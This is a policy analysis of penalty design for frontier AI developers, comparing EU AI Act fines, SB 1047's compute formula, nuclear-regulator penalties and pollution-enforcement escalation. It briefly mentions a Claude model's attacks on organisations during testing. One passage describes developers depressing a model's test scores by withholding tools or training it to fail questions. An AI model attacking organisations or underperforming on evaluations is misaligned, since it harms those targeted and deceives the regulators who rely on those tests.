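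In October it sent requests to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and to Anthropic about its Claude model's attacks on three other organisations. By 6 December it had opened no case against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or January. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The first case may be decided on whether the Act applies, before anyone calculates a fine.

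### Whether the EU can charge model developers by the day

Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when fixing "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but it empowers the Commission to impose only fines. The time limits in the procedural rules also mention periodic penalty payments, but those rules are an implementing regulation, which cannot create a power that the Act lacks.

The Omnibus makes it harder to infer that model developers can face a daily penalty. It added Article 75c, which lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments on certain AI systems, including many that run on the same company's general-purpose model. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union (2026) caps these payments at 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover. The AI Office can use them to make a company accept an inspection, answer an information request or obey a decision that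 it has broken the Act. Legislators wrote an express daily penalty for systems such as chatbots but left the clause on models unchanged. Because the duty to assess systemic risk concerns the model, the invented developer could argue that no daily penalty applies to its missing assessment.

As a clumsy substitute, the Commission can ask a developer to take specific measures and fine it separately for ignoring the request. A developer that paid $600 million and still published nothing could apparently face a second fine of the same size. But before each fine, the Commission must issue new preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to reply, and the developer would earn $42 million in those 21 days alone.

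Other EU laws give the Commission both kinds of penalty. The Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms from using their position against rivals, and the Digital Services Act makes online platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. Applied to the invented developer's revenue, the maximums would be:

| Law | Maximum fine | For this developer | Maximum daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
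| AI Act, duties of model developers | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million | No express power |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | $1.4 billion | 5% of daily turnover, for systems under the AI Office |
| Digital Services Act | 6% | $1.2 billion | 5% of daily turnover |
| Digital Markets Act | 10%, or 20% for some repeat violations | $2 billion, or $4 billion | 5% of daily turnover |
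| EU antitrust law | 10% | $2 billion | 5% of daily turnover |

The 7% fine, set out in Mishcon de Reya's copy of Article 99, punishes practices that the Act bans outright, such as exploiting vulnerable people. The list of banned practices grew on 2 December 2026 to include systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. It does not include failing to assess a frontier model, no matter how dangerous the model is.

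Five per cent of this developer's average daily revenue is $2.74 million, which exceeds its $2 million daily gain but falls just short of the $2.9 million needed if it thinks it has a 30% chance of winning in court. In general, a 5% penalty that is sure to be imposed stops a company whose extra profit from the violation is less than 5% of its revenue. That includes a large firm with one unassessed model among many products, but may not include a start-up whose only product is the unassessed model. At Anthropic's 11% margin, the start-up would gain 11% of its daily revenue by continuing the violation.

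Growth also weakens the daily penalty, because the maximum is based on the previous year's revenue. If the hypothetical developer had $8 billion in revenue that year, it would owe at most $1.1 million a day.

### How close real fines come to the maximum

EU authorities rarely go near the caps. The percentages below use the worldwide turnover in each company's annual report for the preceding year, converted at average exchange rates:

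| Fine | Amount | Share of turnover | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €200 million | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Apple, Digital Markets Act, 2025 | €500 million | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Apple, antitrust (music streaming), 2024 | €1.8 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| Google, antitrust (advertising technology), 2025 | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | 9% |
| Meta, privacy law, 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% |

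The Commission would have to impose two thirds of the AI Act's maximum fine to deter the hypothetical developer. At 1.3% of the maximum, the fine would be about $8 million, or four days' gain. Even at 27%, it would be about $160 million, which is less than the gain before any discount for the chance of escaping a fine. These five cases are a few prominent ones, and the breaches had little in common with a missing risk assessment. Still, a developer that estimates its fine from past ones will expect far less than $600 million.

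The two smallest fines were perhaps more effective than they look, because in April 2025 the Commission also gave Apple and Meta 60 days to comply or risk daily penalties. Apple's maximum was about €49 million a day, so ten days would have cost it almost as much as the fine. It announced new App Store terms in June, at the deadline. Meta did not agree until December to offer users a choice of less personalised advertising. The fines were already fixed, so only the threatened penalties gave the companies a reason to change anything further.

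### Multiplying sales by years

In antitrust cases the Commission uses a percentage of sales both to calculate the fine and to cap it. Under its 2006 guidelines, it takes up to 30% of a company's yearly sales of the products concerned, in the affected part of Europe, and multiplies this by the number of years the infringement lasted. For cartels it adds an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of yearly sales, however short the infringement, and it may add one in other cases. It then adjusts the total for aggravating and mitigating factors, and caps the fine at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover.

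Suppose the invented developer's unassessed model earns $1 billion a year in the EU. The guidelines count a period under six months as half a year. At the highest rates, the fine would be $150 million for duration plus a $250 million entry fee. The total is $400 million, exactly the fine at which a 100-day violation breaks even.

Most of that effect comes from the entry fee. Each further year would add $300 million to the fine and $730 million to the gain, so a developer that had already begun would have a financial reason to continue. Even if the developer were certain to be fined, each added year would cost it more than it gained only if its European sales of the model exceeded $2.4 billion a year. Rounding weakens the deterrent further because, read literally, the rule sets the same fine for a violation lasting 10 days as for one lasting 180. In practice the Commission has often counted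 months or days, and an AI law should do so from the start.

Sales can also be a poor guide to what a violation was worth. The sales method produced a basic amount of only about €40 million in the 2024 case against Apple, which had stopped music apps from telling users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. The Commission added a lump sum of €1.8 billion for deterrence, so most of the fine did not come from the sales method. The guidelines allow such increases for very large companies, and also let the Commission raise a fine above the company's gain from the violation when it can estimate that gain.

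### What a revenue base distorts

Vasiliki Bageri, Yannis Katsoulacos and Giancarlo Spagnolo showed in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (2013) that a fine based on a cartel's revenue can lead the cartel to charge a higher price than it would with no fine.

The reason is that a cartel can shrink its revenue, and so its fine, by selling less. Let the cartel charge a price P for each of Q units that cost c to make, and let e be the expected fine as a share of revenue (the rate times the chance of paying). Its expected profit is:

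**(P − c)Q − ePQ = (1 − e) × (P − c ÷ (1 − e)) × Q**

The right-hand side is the profit of a cartel whose costs have risen from c to c ÷ (1 − e), and higher costs lead to higher prices. Suppose a cartel has costs of $40 a unit and sells 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. Without a fine, it charges $70. If the expected fine is 10% of revenue, it acts as if each unit cost $44.44 and charges $72.22. If the expected fine were 10% of profit instead, it would still charge $70, because the price that earns the most profit before the fine also earns the most after it.

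This result assumes that the fine is too small to prevent the cartel. It applies only partly to AI, because the violation is a missing assessment rather than a fixed price. A fine on sales of the unassessed model would act like a tax on those sales. The developer might respond by raising the price or, more likely, by bundling the model with other products and disputing how much of the revenue came from it. Basing the fine on worldwide turnover avoids most of these problems, because one model's sales make little difference to the total.

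Two of the paper's other findings apply more directly. Revenue-based fines take a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. A fine of 3% of revenue is 27% of a year's profit for a developer with an 11% margin, and 7.5% for one with a 40% margin. Caps based on total turnover also favour specialists, which sell in only one market. If two companies each gain $50 million from the same cartel, a 10% cap limits the fine to $20 million for one with $200 million in total sales, and to $500 million for one with $5 billion. Such a cap would favour a company that makes only AI models over a diversified one like Google.

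Bageri and colleagues concluded that authorities should abandon these rules of thumb. But auditors have already checked a company's revenue, whereas measuring a cartel's extra profit takes an economic study that the company will contest for years. In 2020 Katsoulacos, one of those colleagues, proposed a compromise with Evgenia Motchenkova and David Ulph: keep revenue as the base, but raise the percentage with the size of the overcharge. An AI regulator could similarly base the percentage on how long compliance would likely have delayed the developer. A developer that skipped a two-day check would pay a small share of revenue, and one that skipped a three-month evaluation would pay a much larger share. The regulator would have to estimate how long compliance takes, which is easier than estimating profit.

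### Developers with little revenue

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. If a company like that with no revenue released a model in breach of the AI Act, 3% of its turnover would be zero, so the maximum fine would be the alternative of €15 million, about 0.05% of that valuation. Alphabet, Google's parent, had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, so its maximum for the same breach would be about $12 billion, roughly 700 times as much. A company without sales would also fall below the revenue threshold in the three state laws and be exempt from their heaviest duties.

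The €15 million figure only raises the maximum fine for companies with less than €500 million in turnover. It is not a minimum, and the Commission may impose much less.

Under Article 99, which covers AI systems, the maximum fine for small and medium-sized firms is the lower of the percentage and the fixed sum. The EU counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either its turnover or its balance sheet is below a set limit. A laboratory with 100 staff, no sales and $3 billion in the bank could therefore qualify, unless a large investor's stake ruled it out, and its maximum fine, at 7% of turnover, would be zero. The Omnibus extends the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms, except for prohibited practices. Article 101 does not lower the maximum for smaller firms, which makes it a slightly more sensible rule for rich laboratories without revenue.

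A developer may also earn little revenue from a model because it gives the model away. The AI Act covers models that a company supplies "free of charge", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, and its exemptions for open-source models do not extend to those with systemic risk. An antitrust-style fine based on sales of the model would be zero. A fine based on worldwide turnover still works if the developer earns money elsewhere, as Meta did from advertising when it released its Llama models, but not if the developer is a research laboratory funded by donations or a founder's fortune. A developer that releases a model's weights also cannot fully end its violation, because other people keep their copies, so a penalty has to deter the release itself.

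When an AI unit belongs to a large group, a fine based on the whole group's turnover can far exceed what the group gained from the violation. A fine of 0.1% of Alphabet's turnover would be $400 million. But basing fines only on the unit's revenue would give the group a reason to book sales elsewhere. A unit with $1 billion in recorded revenue would face a maximum fine of $30 million, or 3%, even if its models also improved the group's search engine, advertising and phones. Group turnover is the safer base for the maximum, provided the authority sets the actual fine on another basis.

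### Minimum fines, valuation and spending

A minimum fine, like the one in S. 2938, would keep penalties from being too small when a company has low revenue or enforcers are timid. A legislature could set the minimum at 1% of worldwide revenue for a violation that continues after notice, with a fixed sum as the minimum for companies with almost no revenue. That sum has to be large enough to matter to a laboratory with billions in the bank, so a small university spin-off might need an exemption.

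For a laboratory without revenue, valuation better reflects what it hopes to gain, since investors are paying for its chance of winning the market. A fine of 1% of a $32 billion valuation would be $320 million. But a private company's valuation comes from occasional deals with a few investors, often on special terms, and may be a year out of date. A developer could dispute the valuation for as long as it disputed the violation, and it might lack the cash to pay. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee proposed that convicted companies hand over newly issued shares instead of cash. An "equity fine" of 1% would dilute every shareholder, including executives who own stock, and leave the company's cash for its work.

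Spending on AI development is easier to verify. Laboratories without customers still pay for chips and staff, and a large group's AI budget is a better measure of its AI business than its total sales. The FRONTIER Act already uses such spending to define large developers, though not to set their fines. If the invented developer spent $10 billion a year on AI, a fine would need to exceed 4% of that to deter the violation. The base should leave out spending on safety tests and security, or each dollar spent on precautions would increase the possible fine. Total spending also differs from the cost of training the particular model, a figure some proposals use as a stand-in for how dangerous the model is.

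No single base for calculating fines works for all of these companies. A law that capped fines at 3% of group revenue, a share of AI spending or a fixed sum, whichever is highest, would leave fewer gaps than one that used revenue alone. It would still need to explicitly set a daily penalty for continuing violations, at a rate tied to the company's current revenue.

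## Fines that rise with a model's capability or training compute

Revenue is a poor guide to how much damage a model could do. Suppose two developers with equal revenue both skip a required risk assessment. One has a model that drafts marketing copy, and the lapse adds $2 million of expected harm. The other has a model that can break into the software running a power grid, and the lapse adds $500 million. If each developer has a 50% chance of paying, the fines would have to be $4 million and $1 billion for the expected fine to equal the added harm. A flat $100 million fine would be 25 times too large for the first developer and a tenth of the right size for the second.

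The case for linking fines to a model's capability is that the same lapse is more dangerous with a more capable model, so a flat fine deters least where the harm could be greatest. A more capable model probably also earns more each day, which makes a flat fine even weaker. Unlike a fine based on sales, a fine based on capability would also affect a developer that has a powerful model but no sales.

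### Which developers the law covers and how much they pay

Legislators already use capability, or compute as a stand-in for it, to decide which developers have duties, as the state laws do with their compute threshold. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others with similar benchmark performance, according to a state Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. A threshold like this doesn't affect the size of the fine, so the maximum is the same for a model that barely qualifies and one trained with 100 times the compute.

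A fine that rose with capability would make the choice of threshold less important. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that AB 1, a California bill of 7 December 2026, would lower the state's threshold to 10^25 operations. A week earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected that a proposed cutoff at that level could burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A graduated schedule could cover smaller developers while keeping their fines small, though they would still have to pay for the tests and paperwork.

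### The formula in SB 1047

SB 1047 also based fines on training compute. In AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. The court would price the compute at average cloud rates at the time of training, so a developer with its own data centres could not reduce the fine by reporting low internal costs.

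If the invented developer's $500 million compute cost reflects cloud prices, its maximum fine would be $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Both are far above the $1 million maximum in the law California eventually passed, but still too low to deter this developer. With a 50% chance of paying, its expected penalty is $25 million for a first violation and $75 million for a later one, while the violation gains it $200 million. At that 50% chance, the fine would have to exceed 80% of the compute cost to make the violation unprofitable.

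The formula also applied only to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Failing to do an assessment would not have qualified by itself. The Attorney General would have had to show an imminent danger without the assessment that might have revealed it. The state could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

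Under the bill, a company that fine-tuned (further trained) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The bill did not make clear whether the company's fine would depend on the compute used for fine-tuning alone or on all the compute used to train the model. If only the fine-tuning counted, a company that spent $11 million making a powerful model more dangerous would have faced a maximum fine of $1.1 million.

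The maximum fine also did not grow with the length of the violation. A legislature could fix this by charging a share of the compute cost for each day of violation. To deter the hypothetical developer, the share would have to exceed 0.8% a day if the developer has a 50% chance of paying, and 0.4% a day after notice if it is certain to pay.

No enacted frontier AI law has tested fines that rise with a model's capability or training compute, so nobody knows how AI developers would respond to them. The three state laws that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares cap their fines in dollars, and the EU bases its fines on turnover.

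### How the nuclear regulator does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tied fines to hazard for decades. It licenses power companies, fuel plants, universities and hospitals, and its base penalties are largest for the types of licensee whose accidents could do the most harm. The penalties also depend on the severity of the violation, which ranges from level I, the most significant, to level IV. Only violations at levels I to III normally lead to fines, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

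The maximum is $372,240 per violation per day. It did not rise in 2026, because a government shutdown left officials without the price data for the yearly adjustment, as NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains. Applying the NRC's usual proportions to that maximum gives these approximate base penalties:

| Licensee | Level I | Level II | Level III |
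|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | $372,000 | $298,000 | $186,000 |
| Fuel plants with the most sensitive nuclear material | $186,000 | $149,000 | $93,000 |
| Other fuel plants, uranium mills, spent-fuel stores | $93,000 | $74,000 | $47,000 |
| Test reactors, waste disposal firms, industrial radiographers | $37,000 | $30,000 | $19,000 |
| Research reactors, universities, hospitals | $19,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 |

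The NRC rounds the amounts in its table, so they differ slightly from the figures here. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, partly because the fines account for ability to pay, which the NRC treats as a secondary consideration.

An AI regulator could copy two parts of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) penalty system. First, a licensee's category is known before it breaks any rule, so nobody has to argue about it during a case. Second, the NRC publishes examples of violations at each severity level, and it revised several of them in February 2026 (NRC, 2026).

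The NRC uses a different method for lost radioactive material. An NRC commissioner's vote describes base penalties of three times the average cost of proper disposal. A company that dumps a source to save that cost will therefore lose money on average if its chance of paying the penalty is above one in three. The NRC in effect applies the formula G ÷ p, with p fixed at a guess of one in three.

The reactor fines are low compared with what a reactor earns. A one-gigawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, more than twice the maximum fine of $372,240. But the NRC can also suspend or revoke the reactor's licence, which is a much greater threat. For the invented developer, the maximum fine is about 19% of one day's gain.

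Nuclear hazard is also easier to measure than AI hazard. An inspector can check how much uranium a plant holds, but no instrument gives a comparable reading for an AI model. A capability-linked penalty must therefore use a proxy, and each obvious candidate has serious problems.

### Training compute

Compute is an attractive basis for fines because developers keep records of it and a court can put a price on it. But its link to capability is weakening. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Because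 Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more.

SB 1047 would not have covered models below that threshold, so their maximum fine under the formula would have been zero. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could have adjusted that figure only for inflation. When legislators were debating the bill, 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, according to the law firm Foley. At that price, training a model with half as much compute would cost $50 million, and a 10% fine would be $5 million. By comparison, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

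Newsom's veto message warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. Kaplan's figures strengthen that objection and show how far off outsiders' estimates can be. Sacks associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, at least ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the Claude models' compute had typically been too high.

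A compute-based fine also shrinks as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If the price of compute stayed constant, the maximum fine for an equally dangerous model would fall from $50 million to about $17 million after one year and under $6 million after two. A legislature would have to keep raising the percentage to offset this. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers much of the larger model's ability for little extra compute. A law could count the larger model's compute as well, but then it would need a rule for models trained on the answers of a competitor's system.

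### Test scores

A fine could instead depend on how well the model performs on a test, but scores level off as models approach the test's maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, came out in 2020, when the best language model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. A fine that rose by $1 million per percentage point would have increased by $42.5 million between the best 2020 model and GPT-4, but by only $3.8 million between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

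Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, has not lost its usefulness in this way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on new models. An authority could try to base fines on the same number, but it leaves out capability gained from reinforcement learning, so models that differ in capability could face the same fine. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

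Developers could also manipulate the loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text worse, so its loss would make it look weaker than it is. They still favour a limit on loss as one part of a larger set of rules.

A developer can lower a model's score on ordinary tests by giving it fewer attempts, withholding its tools or training it to fail certain questions. Developers now want high scores to attract customers, but a capability-linked fine would give them a reason to score low on the regulator's tests. The regulator could base the fine on the best result the developer has advertised. This would help with coding and mathematics, but developers seldom advertise a model's ability to design pathogens.

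Secret tests are harder for developers to prepare for, but also harder to defend in court, because a developer facing a large fine will demand to see the questions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected them to play, which was mostly to trigger precautions. Using a score to set a fine requires more accuracy, because each point may cost the developer money.

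### The developer's own risk rating

Many developers already sort their models into risk levels, so an authority could tie fines to those levels at little cost. But this would give developers a reason to rate their models too low. If the fine is $100 million for a medium-risk model and $500 million for a high-risk one, and the developer has a 50% chance of paying, rating the model medium instead of high cuts the expected penalty by $200 million. A false rating could be a violation too, but under California's law that would add at most $1 million.

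Capability ratings can be hard to agree on even when no fine is at stake. Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because AI is automating that research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded from public evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra was giving a personal view and had not seen METR's confidential findings. A fine tied to capability could depend on a disagreement like this even if both sides were acting in good faith.

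Self-rating is least useful in the running example, where the developer skips its risk assessment. That developer may have no rating, as in the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers. If the fine depended on the rating, the developer could avoid the highest fine by never finding out how dangerous its model was.

### Getting a more reliable rating

California has passed laws to establish independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors. The Governor's November recommendations would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

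An assessor's access to evidence does not guarantee that the evidence can support a fine. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this protected information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but an authority setting a fine would need to see it, and the developer would need a chance to answer it in a closed hearing. The authority should also choose the assessor, because one that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to rate the model leniently.

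Fines could depend on broad capability bands instead of exact scores. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Assessors who cannot agree on an exact score may still agree that a model belongs in the top third. If there were three bands, each with a fine five times that of the band below, most disputes about a few points would not change the fine. Near a boundary, however, one point could multiply it by five. Assigning the band at release, before anyone knows of a violation, would at least keep the size of a particular fine from influencing the choice of band.

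The law could presume that every frontier model belongs in the highest penalty band until its developer proves that it belongs lower. The EU's AI Act similarly lets developers contest its presumption of systemic risk. This approach would work especially well when a developer has failed to assess a model's risks, because it could reduce its fine only by producing the missing evidence. Small developers would need an easy way out of the highest band, such as automatic placement in a low band for models clearly weaker than ones anyone can already download.

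### Whether such fines penalise progress

Fines that rise with a model's capability act as a tax on capability even for developers that follow the rules, because courts make mistakes. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of being wrongly fined. If the fine is $50 million, that risk costs it $1 million on average. If the fine is $1 billion because its model is more capable, the same risk costs it $20 million.

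Reserving the steepest fines for breaches of clear duties would reduce this tax, as would basing the bands on dangerous abilities instead of general ones. A model could then improve at translation without changing bands, but might move up if it improved at breaking into computer networks. Many abilities can be used for both good and harm, though, so a model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking too.

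Another problem with compute-based fines is that they count compute used to make a model safer. Under SB 1047's formula, a developer that spent another $20 million training its model to refuse dangerous requests would have raised its maximum fine by $2 million for a first violation and $6 million for a later one. A law could exclude safety training, but developers would then have a reason to label as much of their training as possible as safety work.

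## Raising fines for repeat and prolonged violations: evidence from pollution law

A legislature can raise fines for companies that break a rule again or leave a violation uncorrected. New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine for later violations, but neither state can enforce its frontier AI law until 2027, so no AI developer has yet faced the higher fines.

Pollution law offers much more evidence. US authorities oversee more than 100,000 industrial plants under the Clean Air Act and record each plant's inspections, violations and fines. Most plants run for years, so economists can observe how a plant behaves before and after a fine. Some states also enforce the rules more strictly than others, so economists can compare similar plants that face different penalties.

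### How a plant becomes a high-priority violator

The EPA and state agencies treat a plant more severely once it has a serious or repeated violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery with a record of minor releases. In 2011 a pipeline leaked benzene because a valve was wrongly closed, and regulators designated the refinery a "high-priority violator". The next year it had another minor release and was fined twice as much as it had been for similar releases before. It returned to normal status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

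Some violations, such as building a major plant without the right permit, led to this status automatically. For others, the regulator decided, and one criterion covered any "chronic or recalcitrant violator". To lose the status, a plant had to resolve all its outstanding violations, including minor ones that would never have led to it.

Blundell and colleagues followed 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013 and compared the three groups:

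| In an average quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new recorded violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of a large investment in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

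On average, authorities fine high-priority violators 13 times as much as regular violators. They fine high-priority violators about four times as often, and each fine is about three times as large (roughly $68,000 instead of $22,000). Some of this gap would exist without any escalation, because high-priority violators also break more rules and cause more pollution.

EPA's *Timely and Appropriate Enforcement Response to High Priority Violations* (2014) narrowed the category of high priority violations, so that most breaches of emission limits qualify only if they last or recur for at least seven days. The agency presumes that a violation is continuing unless there is good evidence that it has stopped and is unlikely to recur. State agencies have 45 days to notify the plant of the violation and should take formal action within 180 days. If they have not done so after two years, the EPA considers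 stepping in. Penalties should recover what the plant gained from the violation, which the EPA estimates with its BEN model, and add an amount based on how serious the violation was.

EPA still listed the 2014 policy under *Air Enforcement Policy, Guidance and Publications* in May 2026. But the American pollution studies below cover enforcement between 1979 and 2013, so they measure how plants responded to enforcement at that time.

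### Why plants comply when fines are small

The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that plants comply more often than the size of their fines would suggest. *Regulatory Dealing* (1999), by Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman, notes that the EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes, and that the violators it does pursue can expect to pay much less than compliance would have cost. Becker's formula implies that these firms should ignore the rules, yet they comply much of the time.

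Harrington's explanation was that a plant caught in a violation pays a fine and also loses its good standing. In the model, the authority sorts plants into an ordinary group, which it seldom inspects, and a watched group, which it inspects often and fines more heavily. An ordinary plant caught violating moves to the watched group, and a watched plant that passes inspection has a chance of moving back.

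Suppose compliance costs a plant $10,000 a month. Each month, inspectors catch one in ten of the ordinary plants that violate, and move these plants to a watched group without fining them. A watched plant faces an expected fine of $7,500 for each month it violates. A watched plant that complies returns to the ordinary group after ten months on average.

| What the plant does | Average cost per month |
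|---|---|
| Always complies | $10,000 |
| Always violates, and so stays in the watched group | $7,500 |
| Violates when ordinary, complies when watched | $5,000 |

The third option is cheapest. The plant spends about ten months in each group, so it spends $100,000 on compliance every 20 months. It complies half the time and never pays a fine. If the authority instead treated all months alike, with an expected fine of $7,500, the plant would never comply.

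The plant complies while watched because doing so lets it regain its earlier status. If that took more than 30 months on average, complying would cost more than paying the fines, and the plant would stop. An authority that never restores a violator's status removes this incentive.

Harrington's result depends on strong assumptions. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that it may fail when plants differ and the authority does not know what compliance costs them. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory. Participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and their behaviour changed less sharply than the theory predicts.

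The model also only partly fits the Clean Air Act data. High-priority violators do invest in pollution control more often than regular ones, as Harrington would expect. But the model predicts that plants in the ordinary group will violate until they are caught, and 88% of the plants that Blundell and colleagues followed had no recorded violation in almost seven years. Inspectors visited a compliant plant only about once every three years, so they probably missed some violations. Many plants must also have had other reasons to comply.

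One such reason, Heyes and Rickman suggest, is that an authority dealing with a company at several plants may overlook a violation at one in return for better behaviour at another. Managers may also simply want to obey the law. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of what makes penalties effective, cites evidence that financial incentives, especially small ones, can weaken this motive. A token fine could therefore be worse than none if it leads managers to treat a legal duty as a minor expense.

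### How one fine affects other plants

Researchers often measure a fine's effect only on the plant that pays it, which may make fines look too small to matter. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) also measured the effect on other plants in the same state. They studied 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 state and regional authorities, using the mills' monthly reports of their river discharges from 1990 to 1996. They estimated how a mill's chance of a violation in a given month depended on whether the authority had recently fined that mill or any other mill in the state.

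Fining one mill reduced violations across the state by about 64% in the following year and 27% in the year after that. The fined mill improved only slightly more than other mills, and the difference was not statistically significant. Apparently, managers learned from another mill's fine that the authority was willing to impose them, then forgot or discounted the lesson within about two years. An authority that stopped fining companies would lose most of this deterrence almost as quickly.

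Being fined at all mattered much more than the size of the fine. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by about 7%. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

These estimates rest on just 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. Authorities also chose when to impose them. The study controls for inspections, national trends and lasting differences between states, but if a state became stricter in other ways in the same year it fined a mill, the whole improvement would be attributed to the fine. The mills also reported their own violations, so some might have responded to a fine by hiding pollution. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector on site and found no sign of this.

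### What escalation achieves

A mill's record of violations may matter even if its own fine hardly affects it more than a neighbour's does, because the threat of harsher treatment can influence plants that never experience it. A study of responses to fines would miss much of that effect, so Blundell and colleagues estimated what would happen if the threat disappeared.

They first estimated how much each part of enforcement burdens plants by observing when plants paid for pollution controls. Assuming that all plants have the same costs, a large investment was as burdensome as a $480,000 fine, and each quarter as a high-priority violator was as burdensome as a $10,900 fine, not counting the extra inspections and fines that came with that status. Since other research put the average investment at $1.1 million or more, a dollar of fines seems to cost a plant at least $2.30, perhaps because of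 legal bills and damage to its reputation. This helps to explain Harrington's puzzle, since penalties were larger than they looked.

The economists then simulated other penalty schedules, this time letting costs differ between plants. In the published version of 2020, Blundell and colleagues estimate that replacing escalating fines with uniform ones would increase pollution damage by 164% if plants paid the same total in fines. Keeping pollution at its existing level with uniform fines would require 519% more in fines. A 2019 draft has slightly different totals but gives more detail:

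| Penalty schedule | Share of plants that are high-priority violators | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.3% | $300 | $1.51 million |
| Uniform fines, same total paid | 30.1% | $300 | $3.97 million |
| Uniform fines, same pollution | 2.7% | $1,900 | $1.51 million |
| Fines for high-priority violators doubled | 1.0% | $350 | $1.47 million |
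| Fines equal to the extra damage | 1.7% | $54,760 | $1.31 million |

Escalating fines work in this model because some plants can fix their violations more cheaply than others, and the authority cannot see which ones. A plant with low costs fixes its problem while it is a regular violator. One with higher costs waits until it becomes a high-priority violator and the fines are larger. The authority can therefore save its heaviest fines for the few plants that need them. If it charged the same total in uniform fines, each fine would be too low to make the high-cost plants comply, and violators would accumulate.

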